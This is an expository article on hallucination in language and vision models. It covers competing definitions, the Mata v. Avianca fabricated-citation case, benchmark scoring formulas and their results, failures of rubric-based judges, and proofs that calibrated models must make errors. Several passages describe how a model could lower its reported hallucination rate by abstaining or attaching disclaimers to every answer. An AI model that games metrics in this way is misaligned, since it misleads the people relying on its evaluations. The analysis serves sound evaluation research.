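# Hallucination in language and vision models: what it is, why it happens, and how it is detected and reduced

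## What counts as a hallucination

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is model output that seems plausible but is false or unsupported by the model's input. For example, a chatbot may cite a court decision that no court issued, or a captioning program may mention a bench in a photograph that has none. Programs that reconstruct medical scans may similarly add anatomy that isn't there. The false part usually looks just like the true part, so a reader who does not already know the answer has little reason to check.

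The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in a New York federal court. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT to research a brief opposing dismissal. Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records at least six nonexistent precedents in the brief, with invented quotations. When the court and the other side raised questions, the lawyers at first stood by the cases and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel found that they had acted in bad faith, fined them and their firm $5,000, and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on a fabricated opinion.

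*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 such cases by late November 2026. The figure covers only cases in which a court addressed the matter in a decision, so the number of filings with invented citations must be higher. Eleven months earlier, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712. The number of new cases has nevertheless fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits better models and tools for most of the decline, and does not think the total is large, all things considered.

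A lawyer who cites an invented case can still win, but the mistake also harms other people. Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs* cites a New York judge, Linda Kevins, who warned that invented cases waste the time and money of the opposing party and the court, and may damage the judges whose names appear on bogus opinions. However, an invented citation does not prove that a model wrote it. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) describes an English prosecutor who relied on a nonexistent 2024 decision, *R v J*. The prosecutor said it was a mistaken reference to a real case from 2009, and the court did not explain how the name got into the record. The same prosecution service had admitted in July to putting AI-hallucinated cases before the High Court.

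### How the models produce text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

The program writes by sampling. It draws a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. This loop doesn't check whether a statement is true unless a developer adds a search tool or some other way to do so.

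Developers build these systems in stages, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes for both text and image models. The first stage is training on very large datasets. A model trained only to predict text is a base model, and post-training, for example on ratings or rewards, turns it into an assistant. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and writes text, also needs an encoder to convert the image into lists of numbers called image features. The system maps these features into the same mathematical space as the text, so the next-token probabilities depend on both.

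Calibration and distribution shift are terms from statistics. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are right. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the inputs it receives in use.

### From captions to chatbots

Computer vision researchers once used "hallucination" in a favorable sense. "Face hallucination" meant deliberately adding plausible detail to a low-resolution picture of a face. The unfavorable sense became common in research on systems whose output had to match an input.

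Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, applied the term "hallucination" to captions that name objects missing from the image. One system described a woman on a cell phone as "sitting on a bench" when there was no bench. A second system left the bench out, but its caption scored lower on two of three standard measures, which compare a caption with captions that people wrote. On one of these, CIDEr, the caption with the bench scored 0.87 and the one without it scored 0.54. This is a good argument for having a separate word, because a caption can closely resemble a human caption and still describe things that aren't in the image. Depending on the system, 7.4% to 17.7% of captions for a standard set of test photographs contained at least one hallucinated object, counting only 80 common kinds of object. Those systems are long obsolete. By 2024,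 researchers on vision-language models had moved from listing wrong objects to asking whether language patterns the model had learned had overridden the visual evidence.

Translation researchers used the word at about the same time. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the original notion to Lee and colleagues, who found that small changes to an input sentence could produce a translation unrelated to it. In both fields, researchers could judge the output against the input alone, without checking whether it was true of the world.

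In 2020, Maynez and colleagues defined a hallucination in a summary as any text that the source document does not support, even if it is true. They distinguished two types. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when the article reports a loss and the summary reports a profit. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts, such as the chief executive's age. A widely used 2023 survey by Ji and colleagues made this distinction standard.

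When people began asking chatbots questions without supplying a source document, researchers began to use "hallucination" for fluent statements that are wrong about the world. Later surveys therefore distinguished factual errors, which contradict the world, from faithfulness errors, which contradict the source or image the model received or lack support in it. A sentence can contain either kind of error or both.

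Most recently, researchers have extended the term to agents, models that act in several steps on a web page or a computer. Liu and colleagues give the example of an agent told to press "Submit" on a payment form whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent writes that it will click the Submit button and issues a command to click it, though no such button exists. Here the output is checked against the current state of the page, and the error includes an action as well as text.

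### Competing definitions

These uses have piled up without replacing one another. Some recent surveys simply accept them all: Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, include content that is factually incorrect, logically contradictory, or fabricated without reliable grounding. Others want a narrower term. Four tests are in circulation, and they disagree more than one might expect:

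- The output is false.
- The source does not support the output.
- The training data do not support the output. Liu and colleagues attribute a version of this to HalluLens, a 2025 set of benchmarks that evaluates extrinsic hallucination against the data a model learned from.
- The output is wrong and the model states it with confidence. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, defend this test, after an audit in which most papers did not apply it.

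An imaginary bridge shows how much definitions of hallucination differ. Suppose a user gives a model this text: "The Vellan Bridge opened in 1932. It carries two lanes of traffic." The date is a misprint, since the bridge opened in 1931. The training data contain the correct date, but also a mistaken claim that Ada Finch designed the bridge. The bridge has a steel deck, which no training document mentions. The bridge has never closed, and no document suggests that it has.

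| Candidate output | False? | Unsupported by the source? | Unsupported by the training data? | Wrong and confident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The bridge opened in 1932." | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| "The bridge opened in 1931." | No | Yes (intrinsic) | No | No |
| "The bridge has a steel deck." | No | Yes (extrinsic) | Yes | No |
| "Ada Finch designed the bridge." | Yes | Yes (extrinsic) | No | Yes |
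| "I'm not sure, but the bridge may have closed in 1950." | Yes, if the grader ignores the hedge | Yes (extrinsic) | Yes | No |

Each of the five sentences is a hallucination under at least one of the four tests, but none is a hallucination under all four. The hallucination rates under the four tests are 60%, 80%, 60% and 40%, and the two 60% figures come from different sets of sentences. Under the broad definition, which counts any sentence that is false or unsupported by the input, the rate is 100%, although two of the sentences are true.

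The right test depends on what the output is for. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract wants only what the contract contains. Even a true addition is a defect, because the reader will take it for a term of the contract. Someone who asks when a bridge opened wants the real date. The training-data test is useful for finding the cause of an error. If a model repeats the claim about Ada Finch, it has reproduced its data accurately, and the remedy is better data. But the test works badly for tasks with a source text. It counts the 1932 sentence as a hallucination even though the model copied the date from the text in its prompt. It is also hard for outsiders to apply, since companies rarely let anyone search their training data.

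Kim and colleagues require a hallucination to be confident for two reasons. Current models are fluent by default, so requiring a response to be plausible excludes almost nothing. Confident errors are also more dangerous because the reader gets no cue to check them. They count a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty, so neither "I don't know" nor "I'm not sure, but maybe" counts as a hallucination. A model could therefore bring its hallucination rate to zero by attaching a disclaimer to every answer. They recommend reporting expressed uncertainty as its own category, but this addresses the problem only if people read both numbers.

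Liu and colleagues try to fit the older definitions into one. Their example is a model that reads the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and then, when a user asks where Holmes lives, answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this a hallucination, and a researcher on factual questions might not. Liu and colleagues trace the disagreement to choices that each researcher has left unstated. They ask for a reference world $W$ (a document, a database, the real world, a web page), a specification of which part of it the model can see, and a policy $P$ for conflicts, such as "the document overrides general knowledge". Together these determine a function $T_{W,P}$ that labels each claim true, false or unknown. If $C(y)$ is the set of claims in an output $y$, written in response to an input $x$, then

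$$y \text{ hallucinates} \iff \exists\, c \in C(y) \text{ such that } T_{W,P}(x,c)=\text{false}.$$

This definition produces the first column of the bridge table when the reference is the real world, provided that the grader ignores the hedge. When the reference is the source, the 1931 sentence is false and the remaining additions are unknown, and the definition doesn't count unknown claims as hallucinations. It therefore excludes extrinsic hallucinations, which Maynez and colleagues plainly meant to include, unless someone adds a rule that the source is complete and that anything missing from it is false. This makes the unification less complete than it looks, though requiring researchers to state their reference still seems right.

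A second difficulty is that researchers disagree about cases in which a model may register its own uncertainty but training or the prompt has pushed it to answer confidently anyway. Liu and colleagues exclude these cases because they want to reserve the word "hallucination" for errors that come from an incorrect internal picture of the world. Kim and colleagues would put them near the center of the subject. The formula cannot separate the two kinds of error, since it refers only to the claims in the output, and both may appear in the same words.

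### The dispute over the name

In psychiatry, a hallucination is a vivid perception without an external stimulus. Critics object to using the word for language models on the grounds that a model perceives nothing. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports a philosophical version of this objection, which is that the word wrongly suggests the model misperceives, when it produces text without regard to truth.

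Hicks, Humphries and Slater concluded in 2024 that the right word is "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used to mean speech produced without regard for whether it is true. On their account, a chatbot's statements are true or false by accident. That account may be correct, but it applies the word to all of a chatbot's output. The word then can't be used to count errors, since a correct citation would be bullshit as much as an invented one.

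"Confabulation" has more support among people who want a technical term. In medicine it means a false account that a patient gives to fill a gap in memory, with no intent to deceive. The term suits an invented precedent quite well, but it suits the bench less well, because the photograph was available and there was no gap in memory to fill. Kim and colleagues accept the term for only one kind of error. They ask a model the same question in many equivalent wordings, and also vary the instructions and the sampling settings. If the model never gives the right answer and never expresses uncertainty, they call the error a confabulation; the knowledge is probably absent or inaccessible. If some rewording produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion, after the well-known trick question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" People answer "two" although they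 know that the ark was Noah's.

"Fabrication" is the plainest alternative to "hallucination", and about 40% of the researchers in one survey that Kim and colleagues cite preferred it. It avoids the medical connotation, but it suggests deliberate invention and doesn't describe small distortions well, such as a wrong date. Liu and colleagues consider "hallucination" too entrenched to replace, which is probably true now that courts use it.

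### Can the term be defined at all?

A better name would not solve the problem of defining hallucination. In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, van Deemter (2024) argued that researchers did not quite know what they were measuring even in a very simple task, which is to turn a few structured facts into a sentence. The facts might be that *x* is a restaurant, serves Italian food and has low prices. One scheme, by Dušek and Kasner, uses entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The scheme classifies output that the input does not entail as hallucination, and input that the output does not entail as omission. Van Deemter compared this scheme with the intrinsic and extrinsic categories of Ji and colleagues, and then proposed a synthesis.

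| Output | Dušek and Kasner | Ji and colleagues | van Deemter's synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| "x is an Italian restaurant" | Omission | No category | Too weak |
| "x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" | Hallucination | Extrinsic | Too strong |
| "x is a veggie restaurant" | Hallucination and omission | Extrinsic | Independent of the input |
| "x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant" | Hallucination and omission | Intrinsic | Contradicts the input |

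Dušek and Kasner's scheme puts the output about a veggie restaurant in the same class as the one about a Norwegian restaurant, although only the Norwegian one contradicts the input. Ji and colleagues' scheme separates those two, but it doesn't distinguish between an output that keeps all the input's facts and adds a new one, and an output that drops most of the facts. The combined scheme distinguishes all four outputs by checking entailment in both directions and then checking for contradiction.

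Van Deemter acknowledges that classifying outputs by logic alone still misses some distinctions. It puts "The cat is on the mat" in the same class as "x is a veggie restaurant", even though the subject has changed. If a weather forecast mentions "wall-to-wall sunshine", a program that reads the phrase literally would treat it as invented. Annotators of advertisements had to be allowed to ignore phrases like "amazing atmosphere", which no input supports and nobody could disprove.

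Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, objects to yes-or-no labels partly because they also leave out severity. If a summary of a medical consultation wrongly records that the patient was vomiting, the patient may get the wrong care, whereas the same error about the patient's wife would probably make no difference.

Open-ended questions are even harder, because it is unclear what the input is. If everything that shaped the answer counts as input, even the training data, the input will be so large that it will tend to contain contradictions. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so the input would support every possible output, including both that Ada Finch designed the bridge and that she did not. Van Deemter notes that a different logic would be necessary. The alternative is to judge the output against the world, which works for opening dates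 but much less well for a political essay.

Some theoretical questions don't require settling on a definition first. To study why models make errors at all, a theorist can assume that every plausible output is either valid or an error, and ask how much probability a trained model gives to the errors. The reasoning holds for any definition that sorts outputs into these two groups, whatever reference they are judged against. This is a fair reply to van Deemter as far as theory goes, but anyone who has to report a hallucination rate must still decide whether each output counts as an error.

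## How hallucination is measured in text

A hallucination rate is a fraction that depends on four choices: which questions to ask, whether to count whole answers or single claims, how to judge each one, and which total to divide by. Different choices can give very different rates for the same model.

In 2025, the German broadcaster DW reported on an evaluation of answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity by journalists from several public broadcasters, including the BBC and NPR. Almost half the answers had at least one significant issue, 31% had serious sourcing problems, and 20% had major factual errors. Only the last figure comes close to a rate of factual errors, since a sourcing problem can be a missing citation as well as an invented one.

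### Choosing the questions and the unit

Questions with one short, exact answer are the easiest to grade. Jackson, Keating and colleagues built a benchmark entirely from such questions for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). A program wrote the questions from authoritative documents on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, then revised or discarded the bad ones. For example, it first wrote a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases do, so it revised the question to specify a Privy Council case from 2020. It also discarded a question about when someone last modified the documentation for Python 3.13, because the answer has nothing to do with knowing Python.

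Jackson and colleagues also tested the questions on models from many companies to make sure the final set was hard enough. This helps to distinguish strong models from each other, but the error rates are for unusually hard questions. A model that gets 20% of them wrong would probably do much better on everyday questions.

The choice of unit matters most for longer answers. Suppose a model writes that Ada Finch designed the Vellan Bridge, which opened in 1931 and has a steel deck. In the imaginary case described earlier, the claim about Finch is false and the other two are true. Counting whole answers gives a hallucination rate of 100%, and counting claims gives 33%. The gap can be much larger. If each claim has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others, then the probability that an answer with 20 claims contains at least one false claim is

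$$1-0.98^{20}\approx 33\%.$$

A developer could honestly report either 2% or 33%.

### Scoring short answers

AA-Omniscience sorts answers into four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" is partially correct because it is accurate but not precise enough, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model writes that it isn't certain of the value, the grader marks the question as not attempted, which counts as an abstention. The prompt tells models that they should answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

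Let $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions. Jackson and colleagues use three formulas:

$$\text{Accuracy}=\frac{c}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{Net score}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{Hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The third formula leaves correct answers out of the total, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, not the share of its answers that are wrong.

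These measures can rank models differently. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions OpenAI released in 2024. The figures come from the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's report on its tests of that model. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of the questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The table shows the results of applying several formulas to these figures.

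| Measure | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 22% | 24% | o4-mini |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 26% | 75% | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
| Wrong answers as a share of attempted questions | 54% | 76% | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
| Hallucination rate by the AA-Omniscience formula | 33% | 99% | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
| Net score | −4 | −51 | GPT-5-thinking-mini |

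On accuracy alone, o4-mini looks slightly better, though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. The net score treats a wrong answer as exactly as bad as a right answer is good, which is a somewhat arbitrary choice. But the ranking hardly depends on it. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points, the two models tie when

$$22-26\lambda=24-75\lambda,$$

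so $\lambda\approx 0.04$. Therefore o4-mini comes out ahead only if a wrong answer does less than about 4% as much harm as a right answer does good. It is hard to think of many uses for which that is true.

A model that never answers gets a net score of 0, which beats both of these models. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would have come fourth among the 36 they tested, but they considered the case rare in practice because no model had attempted fewer than 42% of the questions. The hallucination rate has the same problem in a worse form, since a model that never answers gets a perfect 0%. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. By the formula, it must have given a partial answer or no answer to 99% of the questions it didn't get right. A model that small is unlikely to get many questions right,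 so it presumably declined most of the test. This may be good behavior for a small model, but someone who saw only the 1% would get the wrong idea of how useful it was.

### Results on AA-Omniscience v1.1

Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced v1.1 of the benchmark in October. The company removed questions that had become too easy or that it had made public, added new ones, and revised those that were ambiguous or incorrect. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, v1.1 has 3,000 questions, down from 6,000 in the original. Each model takes the test once, without search tools.

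In early November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Carbon at 11%.

Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it answers about 22% of all questions incorrectly. Those wrong answers make up roughly 69% of the questions it doesn't get right, which is its hallucination rate. The most knowledgeable model on the list therefore usually gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. By the same arithmetic, Carbon has an accuracy of about 59% and answers slightly under 5% of all questions incorrectly. Under the weighting used for the two OpenAI models, Carbon is the better choice if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the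 credit for a right one. A person who checks every answer anyway might reasonably prefer Fable 5.1.

Small gaps in net score don't mean much. Treating the 3,000 questions as a random sample from a larger pool gives Fable 5.1's score a 95% margin of error of about 3 points. The two-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 might not hold on a new set of questions, although the comparison is somewhat more precise than that margin suggests because both models answered the same questions. Leaked questions seem to be a smaller problem. Across 86 models, scores on public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points.

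The best net score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* has risen from 4.8 to 54 since the benchmark appeared in November 2025, even though the current version is harder for most models. At launch, *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 39%, but hallucination rates of 64% and 81%, respectively.

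### Scoring long answers claim by claim

A biography or a medical explanation may contain dozens of claims, and a single grade for the whole answer loses most of the information. In 2023 Sewon Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which breaks an answer into short statements that each contain one fact and checks every statement against a reference such as Wikipedia. If $A_y$ is the set of statements in an answer $y$, then the answer's score is

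$$f(y)=\frac{\text{number of statements in } A_y \text{ that the reference supports}}{|A_y|}.$$

A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the questions it answers. Min and colleagues asked models for biographies, and the version of ChatGPT they tested scored 58%. That model is long obsolete, but later tests of long answers use the same idea.

The method counts a true statement as unsupported if Wikipedia doesn't mention it. It ignores abstentions and doesn't measure whether the answer was informative, so a model can score well by writing a few safe sentences. Splitting the text can also be difficult, because a sentence like "She won it again two years later" is impossible to check until someone fills in who won what, and when.

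A 2024 method called SAFE replaced the fixed reference with web search. For each claim, a language model writes a search query and checks whether the results support the claim. Web search covers many more subjects than Wikipedia, but it makes the score depend on the search engine and the checking model as well as on the model under test.

### Scoring answers against a source

Faithfulness tests supply the source, so the judge doesn't need to search for it. Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding, released in December 2024, gives a model a document of up to 32,000 tokens and a request that it must answer from the document alone. The judges first reject answers that don't properly address the request, then check that the document supports everything in the remaining ones. Without the first step, a model could earn a good score with short, evasive answers, much as it can lower its hallucination rate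 on AA-Omniscience by abstaining. The benchmark averages the scores of three judge models from different companies, since a model may give higher scores to its own style of writing.

Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering software, runs a hallucination leaderboard for summaries. Each model summarizes a set of documents, and a smaller model trained for the purpose judges whether the source supports each summary. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries judged unsupported. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives July 2026 rates of 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 5% for Mistral and 7% for GPT 5.4. These second-hand numbers deserve some caution because the article's headline figure disagrees with the benchmark it cites.

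Some tests of professional work are stricter. In the current version of a legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal software company Harvey, models complete 120 private tasks, and judges compare each piece of work with the task's source documents. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This rule seems about right for a legal brief, given the invented precedents in *Mata v. Avianca*, but it would not suit a brainstorming session.

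### Errors in the measuring instrument

The reference answers can be wrong, and the AA-Omniscience formula is especially sensitive to this when a model is very accurate. Suppose 2% of a benchmark's reference answers are mistaken and a model answers every question correctly. The grader will mark 98% of its answers correct and 2% incorrect. There are no partial answers or abstentions, so the model's hallucination rate is 2/2, or 100%, even though it made no errors. The distortion is much smaller for models that still miss a third of the questions.

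Automatic judges are a bigger problem. Open-ended medical questions often have no single reference answer, so developers score responses against a rubric, a list of things a response should or shouldn't contain. A language model checks each item. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether these scores fall when a response contains a serious error. They took medical answers written by OpenAI's o3, had another model insert one error into each, such as a wrong dose, an invented study or a drug that is dangerous for that patient, and scored both versions against the same rubric.

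On all three medical benchmarks, the original answer and the version damaged with errors most often received the same score. Farrow and colleagues measure the difference with paired AUROC, the average over all pairs of one point when the original scores higher, half a point for a tie and nothing when the damaged answer scores higher. A rubric unaffected by the errors would get 0.5. HealthBench, a large set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, got 0.599, which means the original scored higher only about 20 percentage points more often than it scored lower. HealthBench Professional did barely better than chance, perhaps because it has about two criteria per question, compared with more than eleven for HealthBench.

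Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 of the pairs, with two reviewers for each, and in 80.3% of their reviews they judged that the inserted error would change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The two reviewers agreed on only 69.2% of the pairs, but reviewers strongly agreed that wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds matter. The rubrics were especially bad at catching those errors, because a physician writing a rubric can predict that a good answer will send someone with chest pain to a doctor, but can't list every number that a model might get wrong.

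Farrow and colleagues' results are strong evidence that an answer can score well on a rubric and still contain hallucinations. They are weaker evidence of how often real answers contain undetected hallucinations, because the researchers planted the errors. The 13 types of error they used also include omissions and failures to ask for more information, which most definitions don't count as hallucinations.

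Better judges are possible, but attempts so far have made new mistakes. When Farrow and colleagues added a criterion for each type of error, the judge caught 90.6% of the invented evidence but also often flagged real studies as invented, particularly those published after its training data ended. They then tried a simplified version of SAFE on 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored as ties. It flagged about 78% of the planted errors, but it also flagged claims in 55.3% of o3's original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so the flags may be real errors, false alarms or a mixture, and the 55.3% can't be taken as o3's hallucination rate.

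A single test can also miss errors that appear only some of the time. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 report, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They scored the responses to 22 questions by hand for factuality, consistency and timeliness. Many answers were reliable, but a handful of cases showed clear failures of consistency, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. Such variation has less effect on the overall score of a large benchmark. Jackson and colleagues repeated their test ten times on a sample of models and found that the net scores barely changed, since a better answer to one question tends to offset a worse answer to another. The variation still matters to a person who asks a chatbot about asylum support once, because they see only that day's answer.

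Full Fact also found chatbots presenting outdated rules as current, and giving a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. Benchmarks can contain both errors. A reference answer that was correct when someone wrote it may be wrong a year later, and the grader will then penalize models that give the current answer.

### Why rates from different benchmarks cannot be compared

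A hallucination rate is hard to interpret without the total it was calculated from, as the figure in Voss's headline shows. Voss writes that Gemini 4 Carbon hallucinates on 4.2% of factual questions, citing AA-Omniscience v1.1, but the benchmark's own page listed Carbon's rate as 11%. The 4.2% may belong to Gemini 4 Argon, whose rate was 4%. It may also be a share of all questions, since Carbon answers slightly under 5% of them incorrectly. Readers can't tell whether the figure describes Argon or Carbon.

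Converting one benchmark's hallucination rates into another's would not help, because the tests measure different abilities. In Voss's figures, Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest hallucination rate of the three models on Vectara's summaries. Jackson and colleagues tested a September 2025 version of the same model and listed it among those whose high hallucination rates made them unreliable. These results need not conflict, because a model can be good at keeping to a supplied document and bad at declining questions it can't answer correctly.

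Benchmarks also differ in their test conditions. In AA-Omniscience, models can't search and are instructed to abstain when unsure, and changing either rule would change the rates. Scores can also change between versions of the same benchmark, even when the formula stays the same. Most models score lower on AA-Omniscience v1.1 than on the original version, which Artificial Analysis attributes to the removal of questions that had become too easy.

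## Why learning from text produces false statements

Some of a model's false statements come from false statements in its training text, but a base model trained on error-free text would still make things up. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They also show that for facts with no pattern, the error rate depends on how many of them appear only once in the text. The paper includes a test of how scoring instructions affect guessing, but the proof concerns the base model, before scoring incentives apply.

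The analysis divides a finite set of plausible texts into a set $V$ of valid texts and a set $E$ of errors. "I don't know" counts as valid. The training text comes from a probability distribution $p$ that gives errors zero probability. The base model is another distribution, $\hat p$, and its error rate, err, is the probability that it generates a text in $E$.

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model without errors must either be very good at telling valid texts from errors or fit the training distribution badly. This does not mean that every model errs. As they noted in OpenAI's 2025 preprint of the paper, a model that always writes "I don't know" never errs, and neither does one that copies out a random training text.

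### The "Is it valid?" test

The proof compares writing with an easier task, the "Is it valid?" test, in which a classifier labels a single text as valid or an error. The text is drawn from $p$ half the time and otherwise picked uniformly at random from the errors in $E$.

A base model can take this test without further training. It labels a text $x$ valid if $\hat p(x)>1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors, and labels it an error otherwise. The threshold is a sensible one. A random draw from $E$ produces each error with probability $1/|E|$, so a text with a higher probability than that under $p$ is more likely to have come from $p$. The model simply uses $\hat p$ in place of $p$. If $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of the test that it gets wrong, then

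$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta .$$

$|V|$ is the number of valid texts. The last term is $\delta=|\hat p(T)-p(T)|$, where $T$ is the set of texts above the threshold. This term is zero if the model generates texts in $T$ as often as they occur in the training distribution.

For example, suppose only 365 texts are plausible, each giving a different birthday for Ada Finch, from the imaginary bridge case. One is valid and 364 are errors. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just under the threshold of 1/364, so it labels all of them errors. The only text it mislabels is the valid one, which makes up half the test, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}=1/2$. No text is above the threshold, so $\delta=0$. The bound is $1-1/364$, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

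In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) check the bound on a model that always writes "I don't know". Suppose that sentence is added to the 365 dates and makes up 10% of the training distribution. The classifier now accepts "I don't know" and rejects the correct date, which makes up 45% of the test, so $2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}=0.9$. The model writes "I don't know" 100% of the time instead of 10%, so $\delta$ is also 0.9. The bound falls slightly below zero, which is consistent with a model that never errs.

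### Why the bound holds

The proof handles texts above and below the threshold separately.

Above the threshold, the classifier is wrong only when it accepts an erroneous text. Each such text makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model generates it with probability greater than $1/|E|$. These texts therefore contribute at least twice as much to $\mathrm{err}$ as to $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$.

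Below the threshold, the mistakes are valid texts that the classifier rejects. Let $B$ be the set of all texts at or below the threshold. The rejected valid texts make up $p(B)/2$ of the test, and doubling this gives $p(B)$. By the definition of $\delta$, the model writes texts from $B$ with probability at least $p(B)-\delta$. Valid texts account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of that probability, because there are at most $|V|$ of them and each has probability at most $1/|E|$. So the model writes errors from $B$ with probability at least $p(B)-\delta-|V|/|E|$. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

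A model that writes obscure true statements as often as people do, but can't tell them from similar false ones, must also write false ones. This argument applies to any system that assigns probabilities to texts, including systems that don't write one token at a time.

### Why training keeps δ small

The bound would be weak if $\delta$ were usually large. Base models learn by minimizing cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\ln \hat p(x)$ over texts from the training distribution. The loss is low when the model assigns high probability to the texts that occur.

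Suppose someone multiplies the probability of every text in $T$ by a factor $s$ and rescales everything so that the total is still 1. The loss becomes

$$L(s)=L(1)-p(T)\ln s+\ln\bigl(1+(s-1)\,\hat p(T)\bigr),$$

and its slope at $s=1$ is $\hat p(T)-p(T)$. The size of that slope is $\delta$. If the texts in $T$ make up 60% of the model's output but only 50% of the training distribution, then reducing $s$ slightly lowers the loss. Training should remove the discrepancy, as long as the model is flexible enough to make such a simple adjustment.

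This is a weak form of calibration, like requiring only that a weather forecaster's average forecast match the average frequency of rain. A model that knows nothing can satisfy it, as the first birthday example shows. The argument also has a gap, because the loss in the formula is an average over the whole distribution, whereas a developer minimizes it on a finite sample. A model that memorizes its sample can have a very low loss on that sample and still have a large $\delta$. But such a model would predict new text badly, which developers try to avoid.

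When $\delta$ is small and errors far outnumber valid texts, err is at least about twice $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$. Base models rarely misspell words because spelling has patterns that a classifier can learn. No pattern connects a name to a birthday, so no classifier can do better than chance on birthdays missing from the training text.

### Facts that appear once

Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already proved a version of this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* for arbitrary facts, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. They contrasted these with systematic facts, such as 572 < 120523, which follow from rules a model could learn. Their setting had no prompts and no abstentions. They reasoned that if half of all posts about people's lunches appear exactly once in the training text, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it writes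 about.

The newer theorem adds prompts and abstentions. Each question has one correct answer, chosen uniformly at random and independently of the others, so no answer gives a clue to another. The training data are $N$ pairs of a question and either its correct answer or "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the data, divided by $N$. With a probability of at least 99%, any training method produces a model with

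$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;\mathrm{sr}-\frac{2}{\min|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta ,$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$, and the minimum is over all questions.

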